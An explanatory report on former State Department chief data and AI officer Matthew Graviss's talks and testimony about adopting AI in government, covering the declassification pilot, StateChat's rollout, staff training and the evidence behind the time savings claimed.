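# Matthew Graviss's public talks and interviews on responsible AI adoption in government

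## Who Graviss is and where he has spoken about AI

Matthew Graviss is an American engineer who served as the US State Department's first chief data and AI officer. He left in February 2025 and became chief technology officer for the public sector at Atlassian, a software company. At State he oversaw the department's first AI strategy and the launch of its internal chatbot, StateChat. In 2023 and 2024 he described that work to senators, diplomats, conference audiences and the federal technology trade press. Much of the work concerned generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to a prompt.

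### Career and office

Graviss's official biography, the CDO Council's *Matthew Graviss*, lists degrees in mechanical engineering from Auburn and Texas A&M and a doctorate in systems engineering from George Washington University. The council brings together the chief data officers of federal agencies. Graviss spent 13 years in leadership positions at the Department of Homeland Security, the last two and a half as the first chief data officer of US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which has a workforce of 20,000. He has also worked in the private sector.

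Accounts differ on when Graviss joined the State Department. Dille, an editor at the trade publication MeriTalk, gives January 2020. The CDO Council gives December 2020, as did Senator Benjamin Cardin when he introduced Graviss at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, according to the hearing record, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). December 2020 looks right, since two official sources agree on it and Graviss was present when Cardin said it.

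Graviss started as chief data officer. According to Dille, AI was added to his title after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told agencies to name chief AI officers. GovConWire dates his resignation to February 2025, so he held the combined post for only about 16 months. Amy Ritualo was his acting successor, according to FedScoop's *State Department’s top data and AI official departs*. By March 11, his old university had announced his job at Atlassian in GW Engineering's *Public Sector Tech Leader Matthew Graviss Joins Atlassian as CTO* (2025).

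At the Senate hearing Graviss sat beside Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador-at-large who led the department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. Fick said in his opening statement that his own team handled technology diplomacy with other governments and international bodies, while Graviss worked on AI inside the department. When Senator James Risch asked what "the AI police" were going to look like, Graviss replied that his responsibilities were internal and talked about the department's own rules and testing. His statements are therefore useful for understanding how an organization of some 80,000 people used AI, but they are a poor guide to what the United States wanted from China or the European Union on the technology.

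He ran that effort from the Center for Analytics, the department's central office for data and AI, which formally launched in 2020. Its data scientists, engineers and analysts took on projects for other parts of the department. In his written testimony, Graviss counted over 350 requests for support in three years and projects with more than 48 bureaus and offices. Most projects served foreign policy aims, and the rest aimed to make the department run more efficiently. One of his examples was the 2022 COP27 climate conference, where the US delegation included a data scientist who could model the effects of other countries' proposals during negotiations. The center also ran pilots, which are small trials that help an agency decide whether to offer a tool more widely.

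Much of the center's work was done through what Graviss called campaigns, which he explained on a panel that became Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2024* (2024). The center picked one foreign policy challenge and one management challenge, worked on them as fast as it could for six months, improved staff skills in those areas, and then moved on to the next two. After two years, he said, it was on track to complete 16 campaigns, on subjects including strategic competition, cybersecurity and workforce diversity. Two campaigns every six months would make only eight in two years, so presumably the center ran more than one pair at once or he was including future campaigns.

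In Nextgov/FCW's *The AI journey at State* (2024), a reporter asked Graviss why one person should hold both the data job and the AI job. He answered that "good AI rides on good data." Offices would ask his team for an AI model, but when the team asked for the data, it wasn't ready. The State Department had spent several years building a shared platform, Data.State, and setting rules for who could use what. Graviss also told the reporter that he co-chaired the department's AI governance board with the deputy secretary.

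The department's data is largely text, which partly explains why a chief data officer would take such an interest in chatbots. Diplomats report by cable, a formal written message between an embassy or other post and the department. The department produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*. The fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies, invested $18.2 million in bringing AI tools into State's secure systems. In his written replies to the Senate, Graviss said the department held over 60 million cables in total and intended to use generative AI to draw on them more systematically.

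### The Enterprise AI Strategy

Most of his talks draw on the department's first AI strategy, which GovCDOIQ lists as *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Strategy FY 2024-2025: Empowering Diplomacy through Responsible AI*. The department released it on November 9, 2023, according to MeriTalk, six days before the Senate hearing. Its four goals are to run AI on secure infrastructure, build a culture in which staff welcome the technology, use it responsibly, and innovate.

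The first goal covers infrastructure, including how the department buys AI. *State Department Releases Inaugural Enterprise AI Strategy* (Edwards, 2024) describes a plan to speed up procurement while keeping the safeguards in existing approval processes. One of these processes is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the US government uses to approve the security of cloud services for its agencies. Commercial language models had to pass both FedRAMP and the department's own security checks before staff could use them on internal material.

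Graviss explained the other three goals to Nextgov/FCW. Culture included communication and training. Responsible use meant policy, governance and guardrails. Innovation was about "last mile delivery", or getting tools to the people who would use them.

In his written replies to the Senate, Graviss gave a different list of four goals from the published one: secure infrastructure, an AI-ready workforce, high-quality data assets and responsible innovation. This version makes data a separate goal and combines responsibility with innovation. The published list is the better reference, although the Senate version may be closer to how he thought about the job.

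### The public record

Before the autumn of 2023, Graviss's public statements were mainly about data. For example, his article *Key Mile Marker Reached on Road to State Department's Data Maturity* (Graviss, 2022) reported on the department's earlier data strategy.

The most substantial item on AI is the Senate hearing of November 15, 2023. It produced a short opening statement, a longer prepared one, and written answers to questions that Cardin sent afterwards. Nine senators asked questions, and Graviss answered four of them, because most wanted to talk to Fick about China, Europe and trade. The Foreign Service Journal (2024), a magazine for diplomats, printed an extract from Graviss's testimony, so some of his future users will have read it.

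The Federal News Network panel followed in the first half of 2024. Graviss and Susan Gregurick, who led data science at the National Institutes of Health, compared their agencies' approaches for an audience of other federal officials and the companies that sell to them. Guidehouse, a consultancy, presented the series. The network's list for Graviss also includes a 2024 Federal Executive Forum program on AI and machine learning strategies in government. He spoke at AITalks, an AI conference, on April 18, 2024.

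On June 28, 2024, Graviss hosted a conversation with Secretary of State Antony Blinken for department staff, reporters and congressional guests, with employees watching from posts abroad. The day before, the State Department (2024) had billed it as a keynote by Blinken on the department's "accelerated progress" with AI. In the long transcript, *A Conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) at State* (Blinken, 2024), Graviss mostly asks the questions. Blinken announced AI.State, the department's internal site for AI tools and training. Other speakers that day included Elizabeth Allen, the under secretary for public diplomacy, and Kelly Fletcher, the chief information officer. Federal News Network reported on the speakers' remarks.

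Three interviews from 2024 deal with the tools themselves. He talked to FedScoop about the department's uses of AI, including StateChat, and said State was focused on "AI technologies that benefit the workforce." Nextgov/FCW's *State's AI chatbot journey started with collaboration* (2024), published in September, is a joint interview with Gharun Lacy, who ran cyber and technology security for the Diplomatic Security Service. The question-and-answer piece on the wider strategy appeared in October, but the interview took place in late August, so its figures are from the summer.

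Graviss's other appearances are less well documented. GovCIO Media's *State Explores How AI Aids Diplomatic Processes* is an interview with only a brief written summary, which mentions a research assistant for the department's annual reports, the hiring of AI professionals and better data practices. George Washington University advertised a one-hour panel with Graviss alongside an academic and an executive from GDIT, the contractor that co-hosted the series, but the calendar entry has no year or transcript. The guest on a podcast about AI at State that Lawfare carried was Graviss's deputy, Garrett Berntsen, though the episode is easy to mistake for one with Graviss.

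He made much the same points in all of these settings. He said agencies should start with small trials and expand the ones that work. Staff at every level need training, and they should share what they learn because, as he told the staff audience in June 2024, "innovation without communication helps one person." Agencies should involve security and ethics specialists early so that adoption can move quickly. The purpose is to give diplomats back time they now spend at a screen.

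### How to read it

Graviss was speaking for an administration, which is most evident in the written answers. Cardin asked what skills and backgrounds the department would need to adopt AI responsibly. The reply lists courses the department had launched and data scientists it had hired, but does not say what skills it needed. The prepared statement also praises President Biden's "AI Talent Surge". Someone chose which facts to include, though that does not make the facts wrong.

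Graviss's audiences also matter. Senators control budgets, and when Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked what he needed in order to do more, Graviss asked for infrastructure and people. The June event was meant to get hesitant employees to try the tools, and Blinken, the head of the department, was on stage to help. Claims of large time savings there were partly encouragement, and they often came from Blinken. For example, the story of a program condensing 30 cables in about five seconds is Blinken's account of a demonstration that Graviss had brought up.

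On the Federal News Network panel, Graviss said he wanted diplomats to have more time "face-to-face" and less "face-to-screen", phrases Blinken also used in June.

Nextgov/FCW states that it edited the October interview for length and clarity, and most of the other press pieces mix short quotations with a reporter's paraphrase, which can be inaccurate. Federal News Network, for example, described Graviss as the leader of the AI Steering Committee, the department's group of legal, privacy, security and other experts on safe AI use, but he told the Senate in writing that the chair was the Responsible AI Official, who reported to him. Even direct quotations need some care, because he described the department's currency in two ways, though he may well have meant both. On the panel he called it "the spoken word", which supports getting diplomats out of the office. In the September interview he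 called it "words", because "we read, write and engage", which supports using a text-producing chatbot.

Graviss's most trustworthy remarks are probably the ones that didn't help him. He told Shaheen that the passport organization was not using AI, right after she said that passports and visas were her constituents' main complaint. He wrote that the government was generally at a disadvantage against private employers in hiring. He also admitted to Nextgov/FCW that offices kept asking for AI before their data was ready for it.

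Nearly everything Graviss said about the State Department describes it as it was in 2023 and 2024. The department has since replaced the strategy he worked under with a single plan for data and AI, which has two goals and keeps both StateChat and AI.State. MeriTalk dates the new plan to September 30, 2025.

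## Starting with pilots and scaling what works

When Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked in November 2023 how AI would speed up passports and visas, Graviss could offer nothing on passports and instead described the department's method. Its approach was "very pilot-centric", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record, which meant running small trials, learning from them and expanding the ones that worked. He said the department had seen real success this way, but he didn't say how it would decide whether a pilot had worked.

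Graviss told Nextgov/FCW in August 2024 that he and Fletcher, the chief information officer, began by using publicly available tools and data, mainly to summarize news. A diplomat who pastes a newspaper article into a commercial chatbot reveals very little, so staff could practice while engineers prepared the department's own data and secure systems. Graviss and Fletcher then gave a small group of users a general chatbot before widening access, and they decided what to build next based on users' requests.

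News was a sensible place to start because every embassy follows the local press. On the Federal News Network panel in early 2024, Graviss described an officer in Tashkent or Tegucigalpa who gives a tool the most relevant articles and tells it to answer only from those. That instruction makes the tool less likely to make things up, though it can still misread an article. In spring 2024 the department released Northstar, which analyzes and summarizes news from more than 200 countries in over 100 languages. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Blinken described a program, apparently Northstar, that takes in a million articles a day.

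Meanwhile, the data needed work. Graviss had also told Shaheen, in an answer about bias, that good AI rides on good data. He told another senator that data standards were "not the flashiest part of the work". What counts as good data depends on the tool. A model that sorts documents learns from past decisions, so people must have recorded those decisions consistently. A chatbot that answers questions from cables has to find the right cables and enforce the limits on who may read them. It will summarize an outdated cable as fluently as a current one.

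The six-month campaigns gave the Center for Analytics practice with this approach. It ran twelve of them before StateChat, according to the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies. Each team brought users, developers and policy staff together so that they could change the rules while building the tool. The teams tested with small groups and wrote down what failed.

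One campaign digitized and translated more than 115,000 documents and extracted key data from them, which let the department track over $800 million in lease liabilities. According to the playbook, this saved 76,500 hours and avoided $6 million in costs. The time saved comes to about 40 minutes a document, which is plausible if many of them were leases in foreign languages. The estimate would be more convincing if the playbook included how long the work took by hand.

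Having a data scientist at the COP27 climate conference was also a kind of trial, though it involved a person rather than a tool. Graviss told senators that the data scientist's modeling "elevated our country's negotiation position." He didn't name a proposal that changed because of it, so the example shows that a delegation can do such modeling during talks, but not how much the modeling helps.

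### The declassification model

The department's best-documented pilot used machine learning to help review old classified cables. Under an executive order, classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless a reviewer finds grounds for an exemption. In *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer (CDAO)*, Graviss (2023) described a model that marks each cable for release, continued classification, or human review. He wrote that in testing it was over 97 percent accurate and over 60 percent faster than manual review alone, even counting the time for human oversight. In his spoken statement the same day, he gave the same accuracy figure but said the model was "reducing human effort by 60 percent."

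These are different claims. Suppose reviewers need 100 hours to get through a batch by hand. Cutting their effort by 60 percent leaves 40 hours. "60 percent faster" could mean the same thing, or it could mean working at 1.6 times the old speed, which leaves 62.5 hours. It could also mean that the batch is finished sooner, which a department can achieve without saving any labor by assigning more people. The spoken claim is clearer about what was saved, but the written one includes the important qualifications that the figures came from testing and include oversight.

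The 97 percent accuracy figure counts wrongly withholding a cable and wrongly releasing one as equal errors, though their consequences differ. In a batch of 10,000 cables, that rate leaves 300 wrong. If the model wrongly withheld all 300, historians would wait longer for some documents but could still request them. If it wrongly released a cable that named a confidential source, the disclosure could not be undone.

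Overall accuracy can also hide errors on the cables that matter most. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 still need protection. A model that released everything would be 95 percent accurate while wrongly releasing all 500. A model with 97 percent accuracy could, in the worst case, release 300 of them. There is no reason to think the department's model behaves like this, but ruling it out would require separate error rates for wrongful release and wrongful withholding, as well as an explanation of how the 97 percent figure accounts for cables that the model passes to a person.

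The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) is a slide presentation about the pilot from the Bureau of Administration, which developed the model with Graviss's center. The bureau ran the pilot for three months, starting in late 2022, on cables from 1995 to 1997 that people had already reviewed. This was a good design because the testers could compare the model's answers with real decisions. However, "accurate" probably means that the model agreed with the earlier reviewers, including where they were wrong.

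By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume going to humans by 80 percent. The slides contain no accuracy figure or breakdown of errors.

The 80 percent is consistent with Graviss's 60 percent if each remaining cable takes people twice as long as the old average, so that they see a fifth of the cables but still do two fifths of the work. That is about what one would expect, since they get the cables the model classifies with low confidence and also check the quality of its other decisions. They watch for changes in subject matter as well. For example, the training data for a model trained on cables from 1995 to 1997 included none about the August 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania.

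Without the model, reviewers could not have kept up with the growing number of cables, and any cable they didn't reach by the deadline would have been declassified unread. Graviss wrote that the department could now review every cable in time. Making 300 errors in 10,000 is much easier to accept than releasing cables that nobody has looked at.

The bureau then extended the approach gradually. It used the model on the 1998 cables and began a pilot on another type of file. It also ran a separate two-phase pilot for Freedom of Information Act requests, where it had more than 20,000 cases pending. The first phase tested whether AI could help at all. By June 2024, a tool for matching requests was in use.

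### StateChat's rollout

Unlike with declassification, the department had no known task for StateChat and no right answers on file. It released a general tool and waited to see what people would do with it. According to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*, Fletcher called this a break with the usual way of introducing government technology, which was to test a system very carefully until it was "etched in stone".

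Most of the money came from outside the department. The Technology Modernization Fund's $18.2 million investment began in May 2024 and paid for staff and secure infrastructure as well as the chatbot. The department has since committed all of it, and the fund lists repayment at 40 percent.

The first version gave each user a single chat thread, which disappeared after 24 hours. Uploaded documents took hours to process, and the tool had no connection to the department's internal systems. According to the playbook, about 150 people tried it, including security specialists and known AI enthusiasts. They quickly asked for document uploads and access to departmental data, so the team worked on those.

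Accounts differ on how many users the tool had at the start. Fletcher spoke of 300, while another count puts the number at 1,000 in April 2024, before the fund's investment began. The figures presumably refer to different stages or versions of the tool.

The State Department widened access in waves to 8,000 people over a five-month beta test, which any employee could ask to join. Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, reports that the number of users then rose from 12,000 to 23,000 in the first quarter of live operation. The department opened the tool to more than 75,000 staff, so 23,000 users is less than a third of those with access.

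In a typical use, a new officer at an embassy asks StateChat to summarize 30 cables written by a predecessor. Diplomats change posts every few years, so this need comes up constantly. The officer might otherwise skim only a handful of the cables, and can still open the originals to check anything important. The risk is that the summary leaves out an important detail, which a newcomer would have trouble noticing.

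Graviss told Nextgov/FCW that users were "grooming the backlog", software jargon for sorting the list of work still to do. His team also analyzed the prompts that staff typed. The department later turned this into a formal procedure called Thunderdome. The team collects requests from surveys, interviews and office hours, and narrows them down to what is feasible and useful. Users vote on the shortlist, and the team publishes a plan for roughly the next six months. The first round drew on about 800 survey responses and 22 interviews with heavy users, and its plan covered the ten features users requested most.

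This differs considerably from a classic pilot, in which an agency picks a task, records how well people do it now, tries the tool, and drops it if the results disappoint. The argument for StateChat's approach is that nobody at headquarters could have listed in advance what 80,000 people would find useful, and a narrow trial would have missed most of it. One objection is that this approach judges the tool by its popularity instead of its performance. The playbook does require stable software, no critical defects, positive feedback, continued use, enough support staff and backing from leaders before the beta can end. These are sensible conditions for launching software, but a tool could meet all of them without helping anyone write cables better or faster.

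Because the department admitted volunteers in waves, it could have chosen at random who got access first, then compared how long they took to do a few common tasks with how long volunteers still waiting took to do the same tasks. This would have taken little extra work, but it has to be done while enough people are still waiting to make the comparison.

### Time savings claimed in 2024

Without such a comparison, the department relied on estimates to make the case for its tools. Several came out at or around the staff event of June 28, 2024. Federal News Network covered the event, and the specific numbers in its report came from Graviss's colleagues.

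Allen, the under secretary for public diplomacy, estimated that Northstar, which had come out that spring, could save public diplomacy officers 180,000 hours over the next year. That is about 13 hours a week at each of the department's 270 or so posts, which could be right for an embassy that used to compile press summaries by hand. But Allen didn't say how long the work took before Northstar, so nobody could check her estimate a year later. Graviss said officers could use the time to call the reporter and "maybe shape the next article."

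Uzra Zeya, the under secretary for civilian security, democracy and human rights, claimed more precisely that an AI research assistant would cut the time her officers spent researching and fact-checking reports by a third, or 52,000 hours a year. Those figures imply a baseline of about 156,000 hours but don't show how her office calculated it. It is also odd that she gave a forecast, because the tool had been running since February 2023. Her staff had presumably used it for at least one round of annual reports and could have compared the hours with the previous year's.

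Department officials also said the time needed for climate briefings had gone from 9 hours to 9 seconds. This appears to be an observation rather than a forecast, but it compares the time a person takes to find, read, write and check material with the time a machine takes to produce text. If an officer then spends an hour checking the briefing, the saving is 8 hours, which is still very good and is the number the department should have used. Blinken made a similar comparison when he said that work that took days or even weeks could now take seconds.

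The savings may still be real, since translating and summarizing foreign news is slow work for people and language models do it well. The totals are doubtful because they multiply a guess about the savings on one task by a guess about how many people will use the tool for it.

### Growth and results in 2025 and 2026

The department launched the tool under Graviss, but the results from after he left are the work of the teams of Fletcher and Ritualo, Graviss's acting successor.

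The department soon found uses for StateChat well beyond summaries, such as helping to choose members of promotion panels, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job* (2025). By June 2026 the tool had more than 62,000 users, roughly three quarters of the workforce. MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* adds that it had reached 98 percent of diplomatic posts. It is unclear from the published totals how often someone has to use StateChat to count as a user.

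The department finally asked users about time savings in August and September 2025. Smith reports that 3,700 employees began the survey and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyze. Among regular users, 90 percent said the tool saved them time, and the average saving was 1.6 hours a week per task. Regular users who saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the time they spent verifying them, and poor integration with other systems.

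These responses are better evidence than the 2024 forecasts because they come from people who had used the tool. But those people chose whether to respond, and the department warned against drawing statistical conclusions from the results. The focus on regular users also probably makes the tool look more useful than it is, since people who found it useless would have stopped using it. And people are not very good at estimating how long a task would have taken without the tool.

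The funder's numbers are larger and harder to follow. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports average savings of 2 hours a week per user and total savings of 20,000 hours a week across the top uses. It projects savings of nearly 2 million hours for 2026, which it values at $94 million. But 20,000 hours a week is only about 1 million a year, while 2 hours a week for each of 62,000 users would be over 6 million a year. The fund doesn't explain the differences, though the projection may include smaller uses that the weekly total leaves out, or it may assume growth during the year.

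The 2 hours a week is the easiest of these figures to believe. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which AI users reported saving 5.4 percent of their time, or a little over 2 hours in a 40-hour week. If StateChat does about as well, the investment may well be worth it. Even 1 million hours saved a year would be worth more than twice the $18.2 million at the fund's implied rate of about $47 an hour. That assumes people use the time well, and the department wouldn't get that value back as money.

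According to the same article, staff can get gains like these from tools the department already has, such as Google's Gemini assistant, which makes the cost of a custom system harder to justify. The main argument for StateChat is that it can work with cables and other material that is sensitive but not classified. Security approval at that level took about a year, and the playbook argues that the tool would have been much less valuable without it.

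The General Services Administration, which manages property and purchasing for the government, evaluated its own chatbot somewhat more rigorously. GSA combined five weeks of usage logs with a survey and six interviews, and found that 3,959 employees had used the tool in that time. Logs can't measure time saved either, but they record what people did rather than what they remember doing. State has logs too, so it could publish how many of its 62,000 users come back every week.

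The playbook that the department released in July 2026 recommends much the same method that Graviss described to Shaheen. It advises agencies to launch small pilots, scale the ones that show value, widen access gradually and define when beta testing ends, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). It also gives a length for each stage. The groundwork of data and AI strategy takes two to three years, testing takes 8 to 12 months and the launch takes about a month.

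## Teaching diplomats to use AI

When Senator Shaheen asked in November 2023 how the department would keep AI from repeating existing biases, Graviss began by saying he wanted to train staff in data, AI and algorithms so that they would understand that bias was possible, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record. He didn't define AI literacy, but used it to mean roughly knowing what AI tools can do, where they fail and how to use them properly at work.

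The reason for training diplomats is that an AI tool's safety and usefulness depend on the person using it. A procurement office can reject a badly biased product, but the officer reading a chatbot's draft has to notice when it describes a minority party in the terms its opponents use.

Graviss raised literacy again when Senator John Barrasso asked about TikTok and Chinese access to Americans' data. He said the department worried about its own data too, particularly about employees putting sensitive information on the web. This time he started with existing policies, which he said needed to be reinforced and accompanied by training and literacy. He also wanted to bring AI tools quickly onto systems the department controlled. All of these are necessary, since an employee who knows the rules but has a deadline and no approved tool will still be tempted to paste a cable into a public chatbot.

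In his opening statement, Senator Risch had asked for something more ambitious, a workforce that knows how to integrate AI into its daily work. The department tried to teach both caution and skill through courses, experts placed in the bureaus, and colleagues.

### Courses

Graviss wrote in his prepared testimony that department employees had taken 62,000 hours of training in data analysis and AI by November 2023, but he didn't say over what period. That averages about 47 minutes per person in a workforce of 80,000, though some people probably took several days of courses and most probably took none. The total includes data analysis, so employees spent fewer than 62,000 hours on AI.

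The compulsory modules may matter more than the total. Graviss told Cardin in writing that the department had put data and AI modules into mandatory tradecraft courses, which teach Foreign Service officers how to do their jobs, and into onboarding for deputy chiefs of mission, who are second in command at embassies. In his prepared testimony, he also mentioned seminars for new chiefs of mission, but described the material only as "data modules". Training leaders is sensible because they decide what their staff may try, and they sign off on the results.

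Compulsory courses are also one of the department's few opportunities to get a diplomat's attention. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) published a complaint that the department offers little training beyond languages and initial onboarding, with only occasional specialized courses, often virtual, over the following decades. An officer who joined in 2010 could easily miss an elective on AI.

The Foreign Service Institute, the department's training school, emailed staff a list of its AI courses on June 27, 2024. The next day, Blinken opened AI.State, which offered videos, a prompt library, examples of use and the department's own tools. MeriTalk reports that Allen mentioned videos on how to start a ChatGPT account and what a good prompt looks like. Such basic material was probably right for the employees Blinken told to "just get started". Graviss suggested that people make a habit of asking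 of any task, "Can AI help with that?" and move on if the answer was no.

Some of the training was mandatory. Fletcher said at the same event that staff had to complete training before using any new AI tool, according to Federal News Network. This guarantees that every user has seen the rules once, but little more, because people can click through a course without absorbing it.

*Data-Informed Diplomacy*, an official department goal for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 led by Graviss, also committed the department to doubling in-person training hours and the number of domestic data experts by September 30, 2025. It called for training chiefs of mission and their deputies, and for data programs at a dozen posts. Graviss left seven months before the deadline. The targets are easy to check, but they measure activity rather than results, so the department could double its training hours just by making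 courses longer.

### Experts close to policy staff

Courses can't teach everyone to build a model or clean a dataset, so Graviss also wanted specialists "as close to the mission as possible." In 2022 the department began placing bureau chief data officers, who are data and AI leaders, in bureaus alongside the people who run them. Graviss told Nextgov/FCW in late August 2024 that the department had brought on 15 and would soon advertise for more. His written reply to Cardin the year before had described the program as placing such leaders "in all bureaus", but this was evidently still the goal.

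He told senators, for example, that the chief data officer in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs analyzed elections in international bodies to help get Americans onto the committees that set technical standards. A central data team could do the same analysis but would be less likely to know which committee seats were worth pursuing.

Each chief data officer manages a bureau's data so that data scientists can use it. In his written replies, Graviss counted nearly 60 data scientists and fellows from the U.S. Digital Corps, a federal program for early-career technologists. His office had also written a standard job description for data scientists among locally employed staff, the people embassies hire in the host country. Embassies therefore don't each have to define the job themselves, and local staff usually stay when the American officers rotate out.

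It is less clear how much the experts teach. An officer with a data scientist nearby can learn a lot from watching them work, or can hand over every question that involves a number. The six-month campaigns were also supposed to raise skills, and it is similarly unclear how much they did. A good test would be whether the offices involved kept using the methods after the center's staff moved on.

### Learning from colleagues

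Graviss seemed most enthusiastic about staff teaching each other. At the June 2024 event he told Blinken that every post has somebody who can play the guitar, although it isn't in anyone's job description. He said every post also has somebody who can do "this AI work", even if they aren't an expert. He had seen such people among technology officers and especially in public diplomacy sections. The hard part was sharing what they knew with the rest of the mission.

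He had made the same point on the Federal News Network panel earlier that year: "Analysis without communication helps one person — literally." An officer who works out how to get a reliable summary of local court rulings saves some time, but the department saves far more if 270 posts learn the method and don't have to work it out themselves.

The guitar comparison is imperfect because everyone in the room can hear a wrong note, while a chatbot's wrong answer usually reads as well as a right one. A confident colleague can therefore spread a bad method as easily as a good one, which is a reason to have someone check tips before colleagues share them.

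StateChat let the department find good methods without waiting for the people who devised them to come forward. Graviss said his team could analyze tens of thousands of prompts, see how the heaviest users worked, and turn that into training for everyone else.

Suppose a political officer drafting an annual report stops asking the chatbot for a new draft and instead gives it last year's report and this year's notes, and asks only what has changed. The team notices the pattern and posts it as an example on AI.State. Political officers elsewhere try it, find that the tool can't handle documents as long as theirs, and ask for a fix. The developers then decide what to build next based partly on these requests. The example is most useful to people in the same role, since a visa officer has no annual report to update.

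A prompt shows what someone asked for, but not whether the answer was right or whether the person used it. The heaviest users may be the most skilled or just the least skeptical. The team could check this to some extent, because it also interviewed heavy users and tracked satisfaction and how often prompts succeeded, according to the State Department's playbook. But if a prompt counts as successful when the user seemed happy, the success rate will include answers with errors that the user didn't notice.

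The analysis also leaves out employees who never open the tool, and they need the training most. Other channels were better for them. Within weeks of the first tests, the team had set up a feedback button, a weekly newsletter, a discussion group on Microsoft Teams and an office hour, where beginners could ask questions that would never show up in a log.

Staff have since moved from sharing prompts to building tools. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) describes a six-hour hackathon in the fall of 2025 at which ten teams of diplomats each built an AI tool for a training problem. The tools included chatbots for practicing negotiation and an interactive briefing for officers heading to a new post. None of the teams needed a software developer. This is good evidence for Graviss's view that useful ideas come from the field, though a tool that is ready to deploy after six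 hours still needs someone to maintain it.

### Who can read the prompts

Graviss said his team could analyze the prompts employees entered into StateChat, and Fletcher told the June audience that officials could see them. She said this access was meant to help officials learn how staff were using the tool and catch anyone who was "up to no good", whether an employee or an intruder posing as one. However, Fletcher also said that StateChat data was accessible only to the employee.

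Fletcher's assurance was most likely about other employees. One officer can't open another's chats, but the people who run the system can examine what goes through it. This reading fits Fletcher's account of the security testing. She said the department's testers had been able to see other people's prompts and information they shouldn't have seen, and that her team had fixed the problem, so the department evidently required that users be unable to see each other's chats.

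Graviss didn't tell the audience whether his analysts saw names alongside prompts, how long the department kept the prompts, or whether a supervisor could ask for them. The department conducted a privacy impact assessment for its generative AI platform and set up practices for keeping AI-generated records, so officials have presumably considered these questions. Putting the answers on the StateChat login page in a few plain sentences would help staff.

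Investigators need to know who typed a suspicious prompt, but trainers only need to know what kind of job the person does, so the department could remove names before trainers see the prompts. The prompts still wouldn't be anonymous. At a small embassy, a request for talking points for Tuesday's meeting with a particular minister would point to one or two people. But removing names would keep trainers from casually learning who was struggling.

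Government employees generally expect monitoring on their work computers, so few would be shocked by this. The bigger risk is to the training. People who think a security officer may be reading what they type will be more careful with sensitive material, which is good, but they may also avoid the clumsy questions that would show the team what to teach.

### Time away from the screen

The stated purpose of the teaching was to give diplomats more time with people. On the panel, Graviss said the department wanted them "out engaging and less time writing about it". The goal is attractive, but Washington learns what happened at meetings from what diplomats write, and officers often work out what they think by writing it down.

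The argument holds only if the tools save time and diplomats spend that time with people. Some evidence supports the time savings, though it comes mostly from users' own estimates. The evidence for more meetings is much weaker. The Technology Modernization Fund states that staff now spend more of their time on analysis and relationships, but its figures cover only adoption, time saved and satisfaction. Analysis is also mostly done at a screen. An officer who saves two hours a week could use them to meet a local journalist, write two more reports or leave work on time. Embassies could find out by comparing the number of outside meetings on officers' calendars before and after they started using StateChat.

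There is even less evidence that training improved anyone's skill or judgment. Hours and attendance don't measure either, and the 2025 user survey covered StateChat's usefulness, not what courses had taught. Smith reports that 96 percent of regular users would recommend the tool, but people can like a tool and still use it badly. Users also complained about the time they spent verifying answers, which a good AI course should teach them to do, so good judgment may even have counted as a failure in the survey.

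The department tests diplomats' language skills by having them speak and read, rather than counting their classroom hours. It would need a similar test of AI skill before following the advice of the Belfer Center (2025), a research center at Harvard, which recommended regular AI training for every officer and promotions that depend on AI literacy and successful use of AI. Without a test, promotion panels would probably reward the officers who talked most about using AI.

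### Training in the 2026 playbook and the 2025 strategy

In the August 2024 interview, Graviss told readers to look out for playbooks that would help other agencies adopt AI. A playbook for other agencies was already in the plan for the project funded by the Technology Modernization Fund. The department published its generative AI playbook in July 2026, well over a year after he left. By then, the Department of Homeland Security had published its own.

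Much of the playbook's advice on training closely resembles his approach. The department's principle was to "meet users where they are", as Nextgov/FCW quotes it, with resources and training for different skill levels and kinds of work. The playbook treats training as part of building the product, so a mature team includes specialists in communications, training and change management who start work during the first tests, before launch. The department also advises agencies to train existing staff for AI work instead of relying on outside experts, since employees already know how the institution works.

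The playbook allows six to eight months after launch for driving adoption, then six to eight weeks for assessing impact, for which it recommends surveys and focus groups. These are good ways to find out what confuses people, but as with the 2025 survey, people who don't know they are using a tool badly can't report it.

A more promising idea in the September 2025 strategy is to build AI training into diplomats' education, with hands-on workshops and generative AI simulations of real situations, according to MeriTalk. In a simulation, officers can make mistakes without real consequences, and the instructor knows the right answers. The instructor could put a false claim in the chatbot's briefing, count how many officers catch it, and repeat the exercise after the course.

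## Managing risk without stopping adoption

Graviss gave his fullest account of AI risk in his reply to Senator Risch at the November 2023 hearing. Risch's question about "the AI police" concerned countries such as Russia and China, which he expected to ignore any international rules. Graviss spoke only about the State Department's own use of AI, saying, "We have to move swiftly and we have to move smartly." According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record, he said that the department could set internal policy quickly and that its Responsible AI Official had brought on a testing team to assess new AI independently. The department balanced these measures against the opportunity to relieve diplomats of repetitive work.

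Graviss's answer was reasonable for the department's own use of AI, because the department can give its employees rules, test a tool before they get it and switch it off if it fails. It can't do any of that with a foreign government, so his method doesn't help much with the problem Risch had raised.

The department issued its first AI policy in 2023 and guidance on public generative AI tools in January 2024, according to Graviss's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), written to meet requirements from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The January guidance covered permitted uses, information security and record-keeping. It came 14 months after the release of ChatGPT, which is fairly quick for a federal agency, but anyone with a browser could have been using the tool in the meantime.

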